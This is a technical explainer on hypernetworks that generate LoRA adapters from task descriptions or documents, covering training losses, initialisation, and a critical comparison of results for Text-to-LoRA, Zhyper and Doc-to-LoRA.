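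The team's explanation is that adapters for similar tasks don't necessarily have similar weights. According to chanmuzi, they compared how similar two task descriptions were with how similar the two trained adapters were, and found almost no correlation. A hypernetwork trained to reproduce these adapters therefore has to map similar descriptions to very different weights, which gives it little guidance when a new description falls between them. End-to-end training lets the hypernetwork learn its own arrangement of weights, with similar tasks close together.

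This is plausible, though the missing correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. If the comparison used A and B themselves, sign flips and reorderings alone would make equivalent adapters look unrelated. Other work also finds that adapter weights reflect what tasks have in common. *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs* (2024) reports a positive correlation between the similarity of two tasks' adapters and how much training on one task helps with the other. It uses that similarity to group tasks and trains one adapter per group, which improved results for the same compute. Both findings can be true, since Text-to-LoRA compared weights with the wording of task descriptions, and tasks with very different descriptions may still help each other. Overfitting in some of the original adapters also contributes to the 4.5-point gap, because a hypernetwork that copies adapters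 copies their faults too.

The two objectives can be combined. *From Instance Training to Instruction Learning* (2024) trains a hypernetwork to generate parameters from task instructions. It also fine-tunes a separate LoRA adapter for each training task and aligns the generated parameters with that adapter.

### Training on preferences

Both losses so far need a single correct target. For tone, or for whether to refuse a request, it is often easier to collect pairs in which people or another model prefer one answer, y⁺, to another, y⁻. Rafailov and colleagues proposed a loss for such pairs in 2023, called direct preference optimisation. With a hypernetwork it becomes

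loss = −log σ(β[log (p(y⁺ | x; W + H(c)) / p(y⁺ | x; W)) − log (p(y⁻ | x; W + H(c)) / p(y⁻ | x; W))])

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds. Each fraction compares the adapted model with the base model. If the adapter does nothing, both fractions are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls when the adapter raises the probability of the preferred answer by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. The frozen base model supplies the comparison values, so training doesn't need a second copy of the model. This loss suits conditioning inputs such as written safety policies, where the same request can call for different answers under different policies.

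### Context distillation

A document usually comes without questions and answers, but the base model can produce the answers itself when the document is in its prompt. Context distillation therefore uses the base model with the document in its prompt as the "teacher" and the same model without the document as the "student". Training changes the student's weights until its predictions match the teacher's.

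The loss measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For two probability distributions P and Q over the next token t,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) log (P(t)/Q(t))

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. The loss that Charakorn and colleagues use for Doc-to-LoRA is

loss = KL( p(y | x, c; W) ‖ p(y | x; W + H(c)) )

The document c appears in the teacher's prompt on the left. On the right, it appears only as the input to the hypernetwork.

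Suppose only two next tokens are possible and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A student that gives them 0.5 each has a KL of 0.19. A student that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has a worse KL, 0.43, because it assigns almost no probability to a token that has a 0.2 probability under the teacher. The next-token loss uses a single target token. If the target is the first token, the loss is 0.69 for the first student and 0.01 for the second, so the overconfident student scores far better.

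This averages out over many targets sampled from the teacher. One time in five, the target is the second token, and the 0.99 student then has a very large loss. The average next-token loss equals the KL plus a constant that depends only on the teacher, so with enough samples both losses are lowest for the same student. Training on KL reaches that student with fewer examples, because each position in the text supplies the teacher's whole distribution instead of one sample from it.

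Ordinary context distillation uses gradient descent to find a separate weight change for each document. Training on a single question risks overfitting to it, so a language model usually writes several questions about the document first. In the Doc-to-LoRA experiments, writing the questions and training on them took more than 100 seconds for a short passage. At that rate, one GPU would need about ten years to build a library of distilled adapters for the 3.2 million texts in Doc-to-LoRA's training data. Meta-training with the KL loss took about five days on eight GPUs. Reconstruction training, which needs such a library, is therefore a poor choice for documents, even apart from the sign problem.

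Context distillation is also limited by the base model, because its training target is whatever that model outputs with the document in its prompt, including mistakes. Text-to-LoRA's end-to-end training uses correct answers from datasets, so it can teach the model things it would get wrong when prompted.

### Doc-to-LoRA's training data, step by step

Charakorn and colleagues took most of their texts from a subset of about 900 million tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They added passages from four question-answering datasets and removed anything longer than 10,000 characters, which left about 3.2 million contexts. The contexts in the training data average 277 tokens, and the longest has 2,344.

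A larger model, Gemma-3-12B, then wrote ten questions for each web text, in two rounds of five. The questions had to be specific to the text and answerable from it. The prompt banned phrases such as "according to the context", which would make no sense to a model that can't see the text. In the second round, the prompt also included the earlier questions and answers so that the new questions would be different and harder. All the questions are about the text itself, which matters when a user asks the adapted model about something else.

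The larger model also wrote answers, but the team discarded them. Gemma-2-2B, the base model, answered each question again with the text in its prompt, and these answers became the targets. For each answer token, the team stored only the 16 highest logits, the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so storing every logit would take roughly 16,000 times as much space, mostly for tokens with almost no chance of appearing.

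Meta-training ran in two stages. For the first 80,000 steps, the hypernetwork processed each text as a single chunk and generated one adapter. For the next 20,000 steps, the program split the texts at random. Half stayed whole, about one in eight became two chunks, and the rest became three to eight. This second stage taught the hypernetwork to generate adapters that work when stacked. The team also tried generating several adapters per text from the beginning, but training could become unstable. Each step used a large batch, with more than 200,000 tokens of context. With smaller batches, the hypernetwork stopped improving too early.

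The team later tested the hypernetwork on three of the four question-answering datasets used in training. To see how much the results depended on these datasets, they removed all four and trained on web text alone. On a scale where the base model with the passage in its prompt scores 1, the result rose slightly on SQuAD, from 0.814 to 0.838, and on ROPES, a test of applying background knowledge, from 0.906 to 0.923. On DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic, it fell from 0.655 to 0.574. Training on model-written questions about web pages seems to be enough for looking up facts in a passage, but less adequate for calculating with them.

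### How much does the KL loss help?

The same team compared the KL loss with the next-token loss halfway through training, because a full run takes a lot of compute. On SQuAD, the KL version scored 0.819 and the next-token version 0.763.

The gap between KL and the next-token loss was wider in a more unusual test, where the team gave the question to the hypernetwork and left the passage in the base model's prompt, the reverse of the training setup. Recall was 0.385 with KL and 0.235 with the next-token loss. A base model given the question but no passage scored 0.185. The team suggests that KL transfers richer information because it preserves the teacher's uncertainty and its alternative answers.

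That agrees with the argument about sample efficiency. But if KL mainly reduces the number of examples needed, a comparison at the halfway point favours it, and the gap might have narrowed by the end. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the next-token version trained on the base model's own answers or on reference answers, which could matter as much as the loss. The SQuAD score was already 0.819 at the halfway point, compared with 0.814 for the finished system, while recall on the reversed test rose from 0.385 to 0.587 by the end of training. The later steps apparently helped little on SQuAD and a lot on unfamiliar uses, so the SQuAD score alone is a poor guide to when training is finished.

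The target answers also affect the style of the output. Generative Adapter, an earlier system that reads documents, was trained on reference answers with the next-token loss. With Mistral-7B as the base model, it had a higher F1 on SQuAD than Doc-to-LoRA (0.632 vs. 0.515) but a lower recall (0.643 vs. 0.835). It had learned to write short answers like those in the datasets, and more of them were wrong. Doc-to-LoRA kept the wordy style of Mistral-7B, whose own F1 with the passage in its prompt was 0.519. The two systems also differ in architecture, so the better recall can't be attributed to the loss alone.

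The simpler next-token loss can be enough when a question has exactly one short answer. Doc-to-LoRA used it "for ease of experimentation" when training to find a number in filler text, and reached near-perfect accuracy.

### Pretraining on plain text

Good datasets that pair documents with questions are rare, so Liu and colleagues first trained SHINE on 6 billion tokens of plain text.

Liu and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on two exercises in equal proportion. In the first, the hypernetwork reads a text and generates an adapter, and the adapted model has to write out the whole text given only a special command. The loss is the next-token loss on the text. They call this "reconstruction", meaning reconstruction of the text rather than of stored adapters. In the second exercise, the hypernetwork reads the text without its last 10% to 30%, but the adapted model still has to produce all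 of it, so it has to infer the ending from the rest. This is meant to prevent the hypernetwork from learning only to memorise.

After 40% of this pretraining, the standard version of SHINE had a perplexity of 1.32 on held-out text. A perplexity of 1 would mean perfect recall, and 1.32 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 76%. At this point the adapter stores a text, but the hypernetwork has not been trained to make that text useful for answering questions.

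The second stage supplies this. The team had a language model write 15 question-answer pairs for each passage in MS MARCO, a collection of web passages. The hypernetwork trained for two passes on data that was 76% these pairs, then for one pass on datasets with one question per passage. The training used next-token loss on the reference answers, with no KL term. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, peaked at 0.00005 in pretraining, then at 0.00003, and then at 0.00001.

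*From Instance Training to Instruction Learning* uses a different exercise, which it takes from an earlier system called HINT. The program cuts a piece of web text into three segments of random length, a, b and c. The hypernetwork reads a, the base model reads b, and the loss is

loss = −log p(c | b; W + H(a))

The adapter is useful here only if a contains information that helps to predict c and that b doesn't already provide. This task is closer to how people use adapters than reciting a text from memory is. But much of c can be predicted from b alone, so many examples will teach the hypernetwork very little.

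### Keeping the generated weights the right size

Ordinary networks need starting weights of about the right size, or their activations grow or shrink from layer to layer until training fails. Chang, Flokas and Lipson showed in *Principled Weight Initialization for Hypernetworks* (2020) that when the usual rules for starting weights are applied to a hypernetwork, the weights it generates are the wrong size.

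The derivation is short. Each output of a layer with k inputs is the sum of k products of a weight and an input. If the weights are independent with mean 0, the variance of the output is

Var(output) = k · Var(W) · E[x²]

where E[x²] is the average squared input. To keep the signal the same size from one layer to the next, Var(W) has to be 1/k. Now let a hypernetwork generate W. Its last layer computes each weight as the sum of n products of its own weights H and its internal numbers z, so

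Var(W) = n · Var(H) · E[z²]

Setting this equal to 1/k gives the condition

Var(H) = 1 / (k · n · E[z²])

The usual rule sets Var(H) to 1/n, based only on the hypernetwork's n inputs. If E[z²] is 1, the generated weights then have a variance of 1 instead of 1/k. In a layer with k = 2,304 inputs, the width of Gemma-2-2B, the typical output is √2,304 = 48 times too large, and after two such layers it is 2,304 times too large.

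A LoRA hypernetwork has an advantage here because it only adds to W, which already has the right scale. The adapter still has to start small. If the entries of a rank-8 A and B for Gemma's down projection all have a variance of 1, the correction's output has a variance of 8 × 9,216 = 73,728, making it about 270 times as large as the original layer's output. The base model would produce nonsense, and the error signal passing back through it would be of little use. Multiplying A and B by 0.006 each reduces the correction to about 1% of the layer's output.

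If both matrices start at exactly zero, training never begins. The gradient for B contains A as a factor and the gradient for A contains B, so both gradients are zero. Ordinary LoRA therefore sets only B to zero. A hypernetwork can do the same, or it can multiply its outputs by small numbers that training then adjusts. In Doc-to-LoRA, every row of A and every column of B has its own learned scale, so training can adjust the strength of each rank-one change directly.

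Ortiz, Guttag and Dalca described a related problem in *Magnitude Invariant Parametrizations Improve Hypernetwork Learning* (2023). If a hypernetwork has no constant terms and uses common non-linear functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling the input doubles every generated weight. Training becomes unstable because the size of the input determines the size of the weights, even though it may mean nothing. LoRA makes the problem worse because doubling both A and B makes their product four times as large. Ortiz and colleagues recommend converting inputs to a form with constant length and adding the hypernetwork's output to a separate set of learned weights.

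The formula W + H(c) already has this additive form, although W is frozen. For the input, Charakorn and colleagues use normalisation layers, which divide a vector by the typical size of its entries. One sits directly before Doc-to-LoRA's output heads, so vectors that point the same way produce the same adapter, whatever their length. It also keeps E[z²] near 1 at the start of training, which makes the size of the first adapters predictable.

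Even with sensible starting sizes, hypernetworks can require small training steps. Trojan and Gębala found that their plain multi-layer hypernetwork trained more stably at lower learning rates. They used a peak rate of 0.00001 for it and 0.0004 for their transformer version. One likely reason is that a single step in φ changes the adapters in every layer of the base model at once, and the changes add up from layer to layer.

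### Generating a distribution instead of one adapter

All the methods so far train the hypernetwork to output one adapter for each input. When the input is a single question, many different adapters might lead to a good answer, and the question may contain too little information to pick one. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* trains a hypernetwork that outputs a probability distribution q over adapters. Its loss is the average next-token loss over adapters drawn from q:

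loss = E[−log p(y | x; W + Δ)], with Δ drawn from q(Δ | x)

In the version that predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every entry, the program draws random numbers ε from a standard normal distribution and computes each entry as μ + σε. Because all the randomness is in ε, gradients can pass through μ and σ into the hypernetwork. Modeling correlations between entries would require about n²/2 numbers for an adapter with n entries, or nearly 3 trillion for the Gemma adapter, which has 2.4 million entries. Approximations that use fewer numbers performed about the same as independent noise.

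The loss contains nothing that rewards variety. Near a good adapter, the average loss for one entry is approximately

loss(μ) + ½σ² · loss″(μ)

where loss″ is the curvature, which is positive at a minimum. Making σ smaller therefore always reduces the loss, and the distribution tends to shrink towards a single adapter. The paper discusses two alternatives to averaging over K sampled adapters. Training on the worst of the K makes the shrinking stronger. Training on the best of the K tends to preserve the spread, because one good sample is enough, and in the experiments it left more to gain from drawing extra samples later. Its drawback is that each step learns from one sample, which may simply have been lucky.

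A second version stays closer to adapters that are known to work. The hypernetwork outputs a distribution over the proportions in which to mix a bank of trained adapters. This version again requires stored adapters, but it avoids the sign problem because the program mixes the products BA, which are the same for (A, B) and (−A, −B).

In use, the program can apply the mean adapter, or sample several adapters, let each adapted model answer, and take the majority answer. With the mean adapter alone, accuracy was 4.6% to 11.7% higher than with hypernetworks trained to output a single adapter. The paper's argument for distributions is that a single output may be an average that resembles none of the good adapters. This does happen in reconstruction training, but the argument is less convincing for end-to-end training, where a useless average has a high loss. A normal distribution also has only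 one peak, so it can't represent two good adapters that lie far apart without giving most of its probability to the region between them. A simpler explanation for the mean adapter's gain may be that adding noise during training favours adapters whose close neighbours also work, and such adapters tend to do better on new questions.

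## Can a written description of a task replace fine-tuning on examples?

Fine-tuning a model for a new task requires worked examples, often thousands of them, but a person can usually describe the task in two sentences. Text-to-LoRA generates an adapter from such a description, and on average these adapters score close to ones fine-tuned on each task's own examples. However, a single adapter trained on many tasks at once achieves most of the same improvement without a description.

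### From task labels to task descriptions

The first systems of this type generated an older kind of adapter, a small extra module inserted into each transformer layer. HyperFormer (Karimi Mahabadi et al., 2021) took a learned vector for each task and a position in the network, and output the adapter for that position. All tasks used the same hypernetwork, so what it learned from one task could help with others. But the vectors existed only for the training tasks, so a new task still needed examples and more training.

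*Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) used text in place of the learned vector. Its system, Hypter, first fine-tuned a language model on inputs with the task description attached, then trained a hypernetwork to turn the description into adapters. The description stayed in the prompt, so the adapters supplemented it.

Hyperdecoders (Ivison and Peters, 2022) used a hypernetwork that read each input, rather than a task description, and generated adapters for the decoder, the half of the model that writes the answer. This tailored the adapters to the input, but the hypernetwork had to run again for every new input, and users had no separate way to specify the task.

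In HyperTuning, Phang, Mao and colleagues (2022) trained a hypernetwork to turn a few worked examples into either a LoRA adapter or a soft prefix (learned vectors placed before the prompt) for a frozen T5, a Google language model. The hypernetwork could generate useful parameters for new tasks, but the user still had to supply examples, and the hypernetwork was itself a full language model.

HINT (Ivison and colleagues, 2023) generated adapters and prefixes from written instructions, with or without examples, so that a long instruction would be processed once instead of with every input. However, the decoder also received the encoded instruction directly, so the generated weights were not its only source of information about the task. *From Instance Training to Instruction Learning* (2024) continued this line of work and tested its system on P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions, two large collections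 of tasks with written instructions.

### How Text-to-LoRA learned from descriptions

Charakorn and colleagues (June 2025) trained Text-to-LoRA on tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a 2022 collection of mostly simple language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. *Zhyper* (Abdalla, Frey and colleagues, 2025), which reused the setup, reports that 11 tasks were set aside for evaluation and another 10 were removed because they overlapped with the test benchmarks, leaving 479 for training.

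Each training task had 128 generated descriptions, so the hypernetwork saw each one in many wordings. *LoRA Adapters On Tap* reproduces a description for maths word problems, which begins "This task challenges your problem-solving abilities through mathematical reasoning" and continues with instructions to read carefully and work systematically. It contains no worked example and no fact that would help with a particular problem.

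The main base model was Mistral-7B-Instruct. The Decoder reports that the method also worked reliably with Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

The ten test benchmarks were not among the training tasks. Seven are multiple-choice or yes/no tests:

- ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA ask school science questions.
- BoolQ asks yes/no questions about a passage.
- PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.
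- HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene.
- Winogrande asks which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence.

The other three require longer answers. GSM8K consists of primary-school maths problems, and HumanEval and MBPP ask for short Python programs.

### The results, and a second team's attempt to repeat them

The table gives average scores with Mistral-7B-Instruct. The eight-benchmark average leaves out GSM8K and HumanEval. The original figures come from *LoRA Adapters On Tap* and from results that Abdalla and colleagues copied from the Text-to-LoRA paper. They also retrained three of the methods, and the last column averages their scores for rank-8 adapters.

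| Method | Original, ten benchmarks | Original, eight benchmarks | Re-run, eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 55.8 | 60.0 | – |
| Description in the prompt | 60.6 | 65.8 | – |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 61.0 | 66.5 | – |
| One adapter trained on all 479 tasks | 66.3 | 71.9 | 71.1 |
| Hyperdecoders | 67.3 | 73.6 | – |
| Text-to-LoRA | 67.7 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| One adapter per benchmark | – | 75.8 | 75.9 |

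Fine-tuning on each benchmark's own examples adds 15.8 points to the unadapted model's score. Text-to-LoRA adds 13.9 points, or 88% as much, without using any examples from the benchmark. The Decoder describes Text-to-LoRA's score as about 98% of what the per-benchmark adapters reach, but this overstates the benefit of the method because the unadapted model already reaches 79% of their score.

Putting the same kind of description in the prompt adds only 5.8 points. This comparison is slightly unfair to prompting because the hypernetwork had trained on 479 datasets, while the prompted model had no extra training. On GSM8K, the model scores exactly 40.9 with a plain prompt, with the description and with three examples. All three runs may have used the same prompt for that benchmark, which would make the ten-benchmark averages slightly weaker evidence about prompting than they appear.

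### How much does the description contribute?

The shared adapter is the same for every task, so it shows how much a model can gain from multi-task training alone. In the original results, it provides 11.9 points of Text-to-LoRA's 13.9-point gain. Generating a different adapter for each description can account for at most the remaining 2.0 points, which close about half of the gap between the shared adapter and the per-benchmark ones. In the re-run, Text-to-LoRA beats the shared adapter by only 0.8 points, about a sixth of that gap.

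Abdalla and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between Text-to-LoRA and the shared adapter. Their test compares how the methods rank on each benchmark, and with only ten benchmarks it would easily miss a small real advantage. Text-to-LoRA probably has one, since in the re-run its rank-8 version beats the rank-8 shared adapter on eight of the ten benchmarks, and its average is also higher at ranks 16 and 32. But the largest margin, 3.7 points on HumanEval, is about six of that benchmark's 164 problems.

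Zhyper, the system that Abdalla and colleagues built, gives a better idea of how little needs to change from task to task. It trains one A and one B for each adapted matrix in the ordinary way and uses them for every task. The hypernetwork only generates a list z of r numbers, which scales the r rank-one changes up or down. In the notation used so far, the correction is

B diag(z) A = z₁b₁a₁ + z₂b₂a₂ + … + z_r b_r a_r

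where diag(z) is a matrix with the entries of z on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Zhyper adapts two matrices in each of Mistral's 32 layers. At rank 8 the description therefore determines 2 × 32 × 8 = 512 numbers, while the 3.4 million entries of A and B stay the same. Zhyper averaged 65.9 on the ten benchmarks, compared with 66.7 for Text-to-LoRA at the same rank. Generating all 3.4 million entries from the description improved the score by less than a point.

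Charakorn and colleagues also found that adapters score lower on a benchmark when generated from descriptions that don't match it, according to their conference poster. The Decoder reports that vague descriptions hurt too, and shows a GSM8K problem about counting sheep that the model gets right with task-specific descriptions and wrong with a generic one. So the hypernetwork does use the text, but according to a summary of the team's code repository, the end-to-end version generates "reasonable" adapters even from random descriptions.

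These two findings are consistent if most of each generated adapter is common to all tasks and a smaller part depends on the description. Random text would then still produce the common part, and a wrong description would add an unhelpful correction to it. In the poster's map of the hypernetwork's internal activations, different tasks form separate groups. This confirms that the adapters differ between tasks, but it doesn't measure how much the differences help.

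The small margin may have as much to do with the benchmarks as with the method. A maths word problem is easy to recognise, and a multiple-choice question comes with its options, so a description adds very little and a shared adapter can respond correctly to each kind of question without one. Hyperdecoders supports this explanation, since it received only the questions and scored within half a point of Text-to-LoRA. Descriptions should matter more when the same input could call for different outputs, which the ten benchmarks hardly test. Given a customer's email, for example, one user may want a summary, another a reply and a third a yes or no on whether it mentions a refund.

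### Descriptions of a culture

In a second experiment, Abdalla and colleagues used descriptions of national cultures, such as "Think like someone from Argentina". The training data came from Reddit forums where people ask residents of a country questions, and the test was CulturalBench, a set of questions about customs, food and etiquette in 45 countries. In its hard version, the model must judge four statements per question as true or false and get all four right.

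| Method | Countries not in training, easy | Countries not in training, hard |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 53.9 | 30.5 |
| Description in the prompt | 62.9 | 31.5 |
| One shared adapter | 64.9 | 29.1 |
| Text-to-LoRA | 63.6 | 32.1 |
| Zhyper | 67.8 | 36.3 |

Here Zhyper clearly outperformed the shared adapter. For countries in the training data, it even beat adapters trained separately for each culture, by 70.2 to 67.6 on the easy version and 40.4 to 31.8 on the hard one. Text-to-LoRA received the same descriptions but did worse than the shared adapter on the easy version.

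The descriptions are unlikely to explain Zhyper's lead. Questions in CulturalBench often name the country, such as one about "Korean dining etiquette", so the description again repeats information the model already has. A version of Zhyper that received a code for each country instead of a description did about as well on the countries it had trained on (70.3 and 40.6). Text is still necessary for a new country, which has no code. A more likely reason for the lead is that Zhyper has far fewer parameters to learn than Text-to-LoRA and overfits less to the Reddit data. Generating the adapters from another country's description would be a simple way to test whether the descriptions matter.

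### Which tasks gain least?

The re-run's scores for each benchmark are listed here in order of how much Text-to-LoRA improves on the unadapted model. All adapters are rank 8.

| Benchmark | No adapter | Shared adapter | Text-to-LoRA | Own adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 54.2 | 69.2 | 71.6 | 77.4 |
| Winogrande | 45.0 | 60.5 | 59.4 | 57.0 |
| HellaSwag | 49.7 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 87.9 |
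| BoolQ | 71.6 | 84.0 | 84.7 | 88.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.8 | 87.3 | 88.4 | 88.3 |
| PIQA | 72.8 | 81.5 | 83.1 | 86.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 65.4 | 74.0 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| GSM8K | 40.9 | 47.5 | 47.6 | 50.2 |
| MBPP | 43.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 | 47.9 |
| HumanEval | 37.2 | 39.6 | 43.3 | – |

Scores rise least on the maths and programming tests, by 6 to 7 points each, compared with 10 to 17 on the multiple-choice and yes/no tests. Fine-tuning on GSM8K's own examples adds only 9.3 points, so the smaller gains aren't specific to descriptions. A small adapter can apparently change how a model approaches a question more easily than it can improve the model's arithmetic.

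Some of the larger gains probably come from learning the expected answer format. Winogrande questions have two options, so guessing would score about 50, yet the unadapted model scores 45.0, presumably because it often failed to give its answer in the form the scoring program expected. Training on hundreds of tasks with short, definite answers would fix that without improving the model's common sense.

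Text-to-LoRA falls behind fine-tuning by far the most on HellaSwag, where it scores 63.1 and an adapter trained on the benchmark itself scores 87.9. This accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total gap across the eight benchmarks. On the other seven, the benchmark-specific adapters average 74.2 and Text-to-LoRA averages 73.2. A language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, which were then selected because they fooled other models. Examples can teach a model to recognise such endings, but it would be very hard to describe how to tell them from the right ones.

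The per-benchmark adapters are not an upper limit on performance. Text-to-LoRA beats them on four benchmarks, and their average score in the re-run drops from 75.9 at rank 8 to 72.2 at rank 32, probably because the larger adapters overfit. More careful fine-tuning might well have a larger advantage over generated adapters than these tables show.

### Example prompts instead of a description

*Drag-and-Drop LLMs* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the description with a handful of prompts from the new task, without their answers. A small text encoder turns the prompts into vectors, and a convolutional network expands these into a complete set of LoRA matrices within seconds. The training data pairs batches of prompts with stored adapters, so the method is a form of reconstruction training.

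Unlabelled prompts are often easy to get. A company that wants to automate its support desk already has thousands of customer messages, with a real range of length and vocabulary that a two-sentence description would leave out. But prompts without answers may not reveal what the user wants. The same batch of reviews could be meant for sentiment analysis or for sorting by whether they mention the price. To distinguish these tasks, the prompts would have to include the instruction, which is itself a description of the task.

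The main result is an average gain of up to 30% over "the strongest training LoRAs" on unseen tests of common sense, maths, programming and image understanding. These LoRAs are the adapters that the generator learned from, which were trained on other datasets. Outperforming them shows that the generator does more than retrieve the best adapter in its library. But it doesn't show that the generator can replace labelled examples, which would require a comparison with fine-tuning on the new dataset.

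The result conflicts somewhat with Text-to-LoRA's, where reconstruction training generalised poorly to new tasks. The input may explain the difference, because two similar tasks can have very different descriptions, whereas a batch of real prompts gives the generator direct evidence of what the tasks have in common.

*LoRAGen* also uses a written description, but generates adapters by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. It compares full products BA during training, which avoids the sign problem. On tasks like those in training, its adapters reached 96.0% of the performance of task-specific adapters with FLAN-T5-large, an older Google model, but only 72.7% with Gemma-2-2B. On unseen tasks it scored 40.2%, nearly 5% above the competing methods. A review of the field, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), concludes that adapters from such generators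 typically do worse than direct fine-tuning and that nobody has yet shown them working on larger general-purpose models.

### Newer tests, and combining descriptions with examples

*SkillSmith* (2026), which trains a system to combine skills stored in weights with knowledge supplied as text, calls the tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions "arguably trivial for contemporary base language models". An adapter can add little if the model can already do the task when asked.

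*SkillSmith* compared several methods on ten held-out tasks from the collection using Elo ratings, which rank methods by their results against each other. Without any examples from the new task, the versions of SkillSmith and plain in-context learning were rated above all the other methods, so prompting was a much stronger baseline here than in the Text-to-LoRA results. A version of SkillSmith trained only on synthetic tasks, each combining several simpler ones, was rated above in-context learning, and further training on Super-NaturalInstructions gave the best result.

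Once the methods could also fine-tune on the new task's own data, the top three had nearly the same ratings. *SkillSmith* suggests that this is because the tasks are simple and each has about a thousand examples. With that many examples, the starting point for fine-tuning makes little difference.

A generated adapter may be most useful when there are fewer examples, because the starting point could matter more. Phang and colleagues found in 2022 that fine-tuning gave better results when it started from generated parameters. A developer with a clear description and fifty labelled examples can use both, first generating an adapter from the description and then correcting it with a short training run on most of the examples. The rest can be held back to check whether the result has improved.

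## Can a document be turned into weights in one pass?

A hypernetwork can turn a short passage into an adapter that lets a language model answer most simple questions about it, though less accurately than if the passage were in the prompt. The loss of accuracy is much greater for longer documents. Researchers use the term "internalisation" for moving information from a text into weights so that the model can use it without the text.

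To measure success, researchers ask the adapted model questions about the document without including it in the prompt, then compare the score with that of the base model with the document in its prompt. They also need the base model's score without the document, because it may already know some of the answers. Suppose a model scores 40 without the document, 80 with it, and 60 with a generated adapter. Papers often report only the share of the prompted score that the adapter reaches, which is 75% here, although the adapter provides only half of the improvement that comes from having the document.

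### From reading to answer

In one example from Charakorn and colleagues, a SQuAD passage about the Soviet war in Afghanistan includes an estimate of 16,000 to 35,000 Muslim volunteers. The frozen base model, Gemma-2-2B, processes the passage once. Doc-to-LoRA's hypernetwork turns the resulting activations into a rank-8 adapter, which is added to the base model, and the passage is no longer needed. The next prompt contains the question of how many Muslims came from around the world to fight and an instruction to output only the answer. The adapted model outputs "16,000 to 35,000". The same adapter can be used for the next question about the passage.

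The paper scores answers with ROUGE-L, which calculates precision, recall and F1 from the longest series of words that the answer and the reference answer share in the same order. The short answer above has an F1 of 1. In another experiment, the model answered the same question with a full sentence containing the right figures, which scored only 0.385. Differences in answer length affect many comparisons between these systems.

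### Finding one number in filler text

Charakorn and colleagues began with an artificial test called needle in a haystack. A sentence such as "The special magic number is 0042" appears at a random place in a long filler text, and the model has to give the number. They trained a simplified hypernetwork on 640,000 texts of 32 to 256 tokens, which took about three hours on one GPU. They then tested it on texts of up to about 131,000 tokens, split into chunks of at most 1,024 tokens.

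With the text in its prompt, Gemma-2-2B found the number every time up to 8,000 tokens, the limit of its context window. Beyond that, its accuracy dropped sharply. With the generated adapter instead, it found the number every time over the same range and nearly every time up to about 40,000 tokens, more than 150 times the length of the longest training text. Its accuracy then declined gradually.

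This is an impressive result for combining chunks. At 40,000 tokens, about 39 of the 40 chunks contain no number, and the sum of their adapters must not overwhelm the adapter from the chunk that does. But the question was the same in training and testing, so the hypernetwork could learn to pick out one kind of sentence and ignore the rest. It only had to store one of 10,000 possible numbers, whereas a real document contains many facts and the user could ask about any of them. The advantage over prompting also depends on Gemma's small context window. Charakorn and colleagues note that the task is trivial for Qwen3-4B, which has a much longer one.

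### Questions about a single passage

The more realistic tests used the full hypernetwork, trained on 3.2 million texts, and up to 500 questions per dataset. On SQuAD, the adapted model reached 82.5% (81.4% in some of the paper's tables) of the score that Gemma-2-2B gets with the passage in its prompt. Recall was 0.740 with the adapter, 0.886 with the passage in the prompt and 0.185 with neither, so the adapter provided 79% of the improvement in recall that the passage gives. The adapter worked about as well as shortening the passage to 40% of its length with LLMLingua-2, a program that deletes less important words.

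The relative scores on the other two reading tests were 0.655 for DROP and 0.906 for ROPES. The ROPES result is less impressive because a model can do fairly well on that test without the passage. In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Qwen3-4B scored 35.6 on ROPES without the passage and 57.1 with it.

On 100 SQuAD examples, Charakorn and colleagues compared Doc-to-LoRA with ordinary context distillation, which trains a separate adapter for each text:

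| Method | Score relative to passage in prompt |
|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 0.988 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.866 |
| Distillation on 100 generated questions | 0.650 |
| Distillation on 50 generated questions | 0.601 |
| Distillation on 20 generated questions | 0.506 |

Distillation on the test question shows that a rank-8 adapter can hold the answer to any one question, so the adapter's size can't be the only reason Doc-to-LoRA falls short. This distillation is impractical, though, because nobody knows the question in advance.

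The team thinks the hypernetwork does better than distillation, the process it imitates, because it has trained on questions about millions of texts and learned what people tend to ask, while distillation learns only from the questions written for one text. Distillation was still improving at 100 questions, which took more than ten minutes per example, and the team expects it to overtake Doc-to-LoRA with hundreds or thousands. The size of the lead is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives distillation on 20 questions a SQuAD score of 0.689, far above the 0.506 here.

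### Long documents

The longest text in Doc-to-LoRA's training data has 2,344 tokens, but Charakorn and colleagues tested the system on documents of up to 32,000 tokens from three datasets. 2WikiMultihopQA has questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, MultiFieldQA covers documents from a range of fields, and QASPER contains questions about research papers. The scores are again relative to the base model with the document in its prompt, where documents that don't fit are shortened.

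| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | MultiFieldQA | QASPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question | 0.90 | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Distillation on 5 generated questions | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

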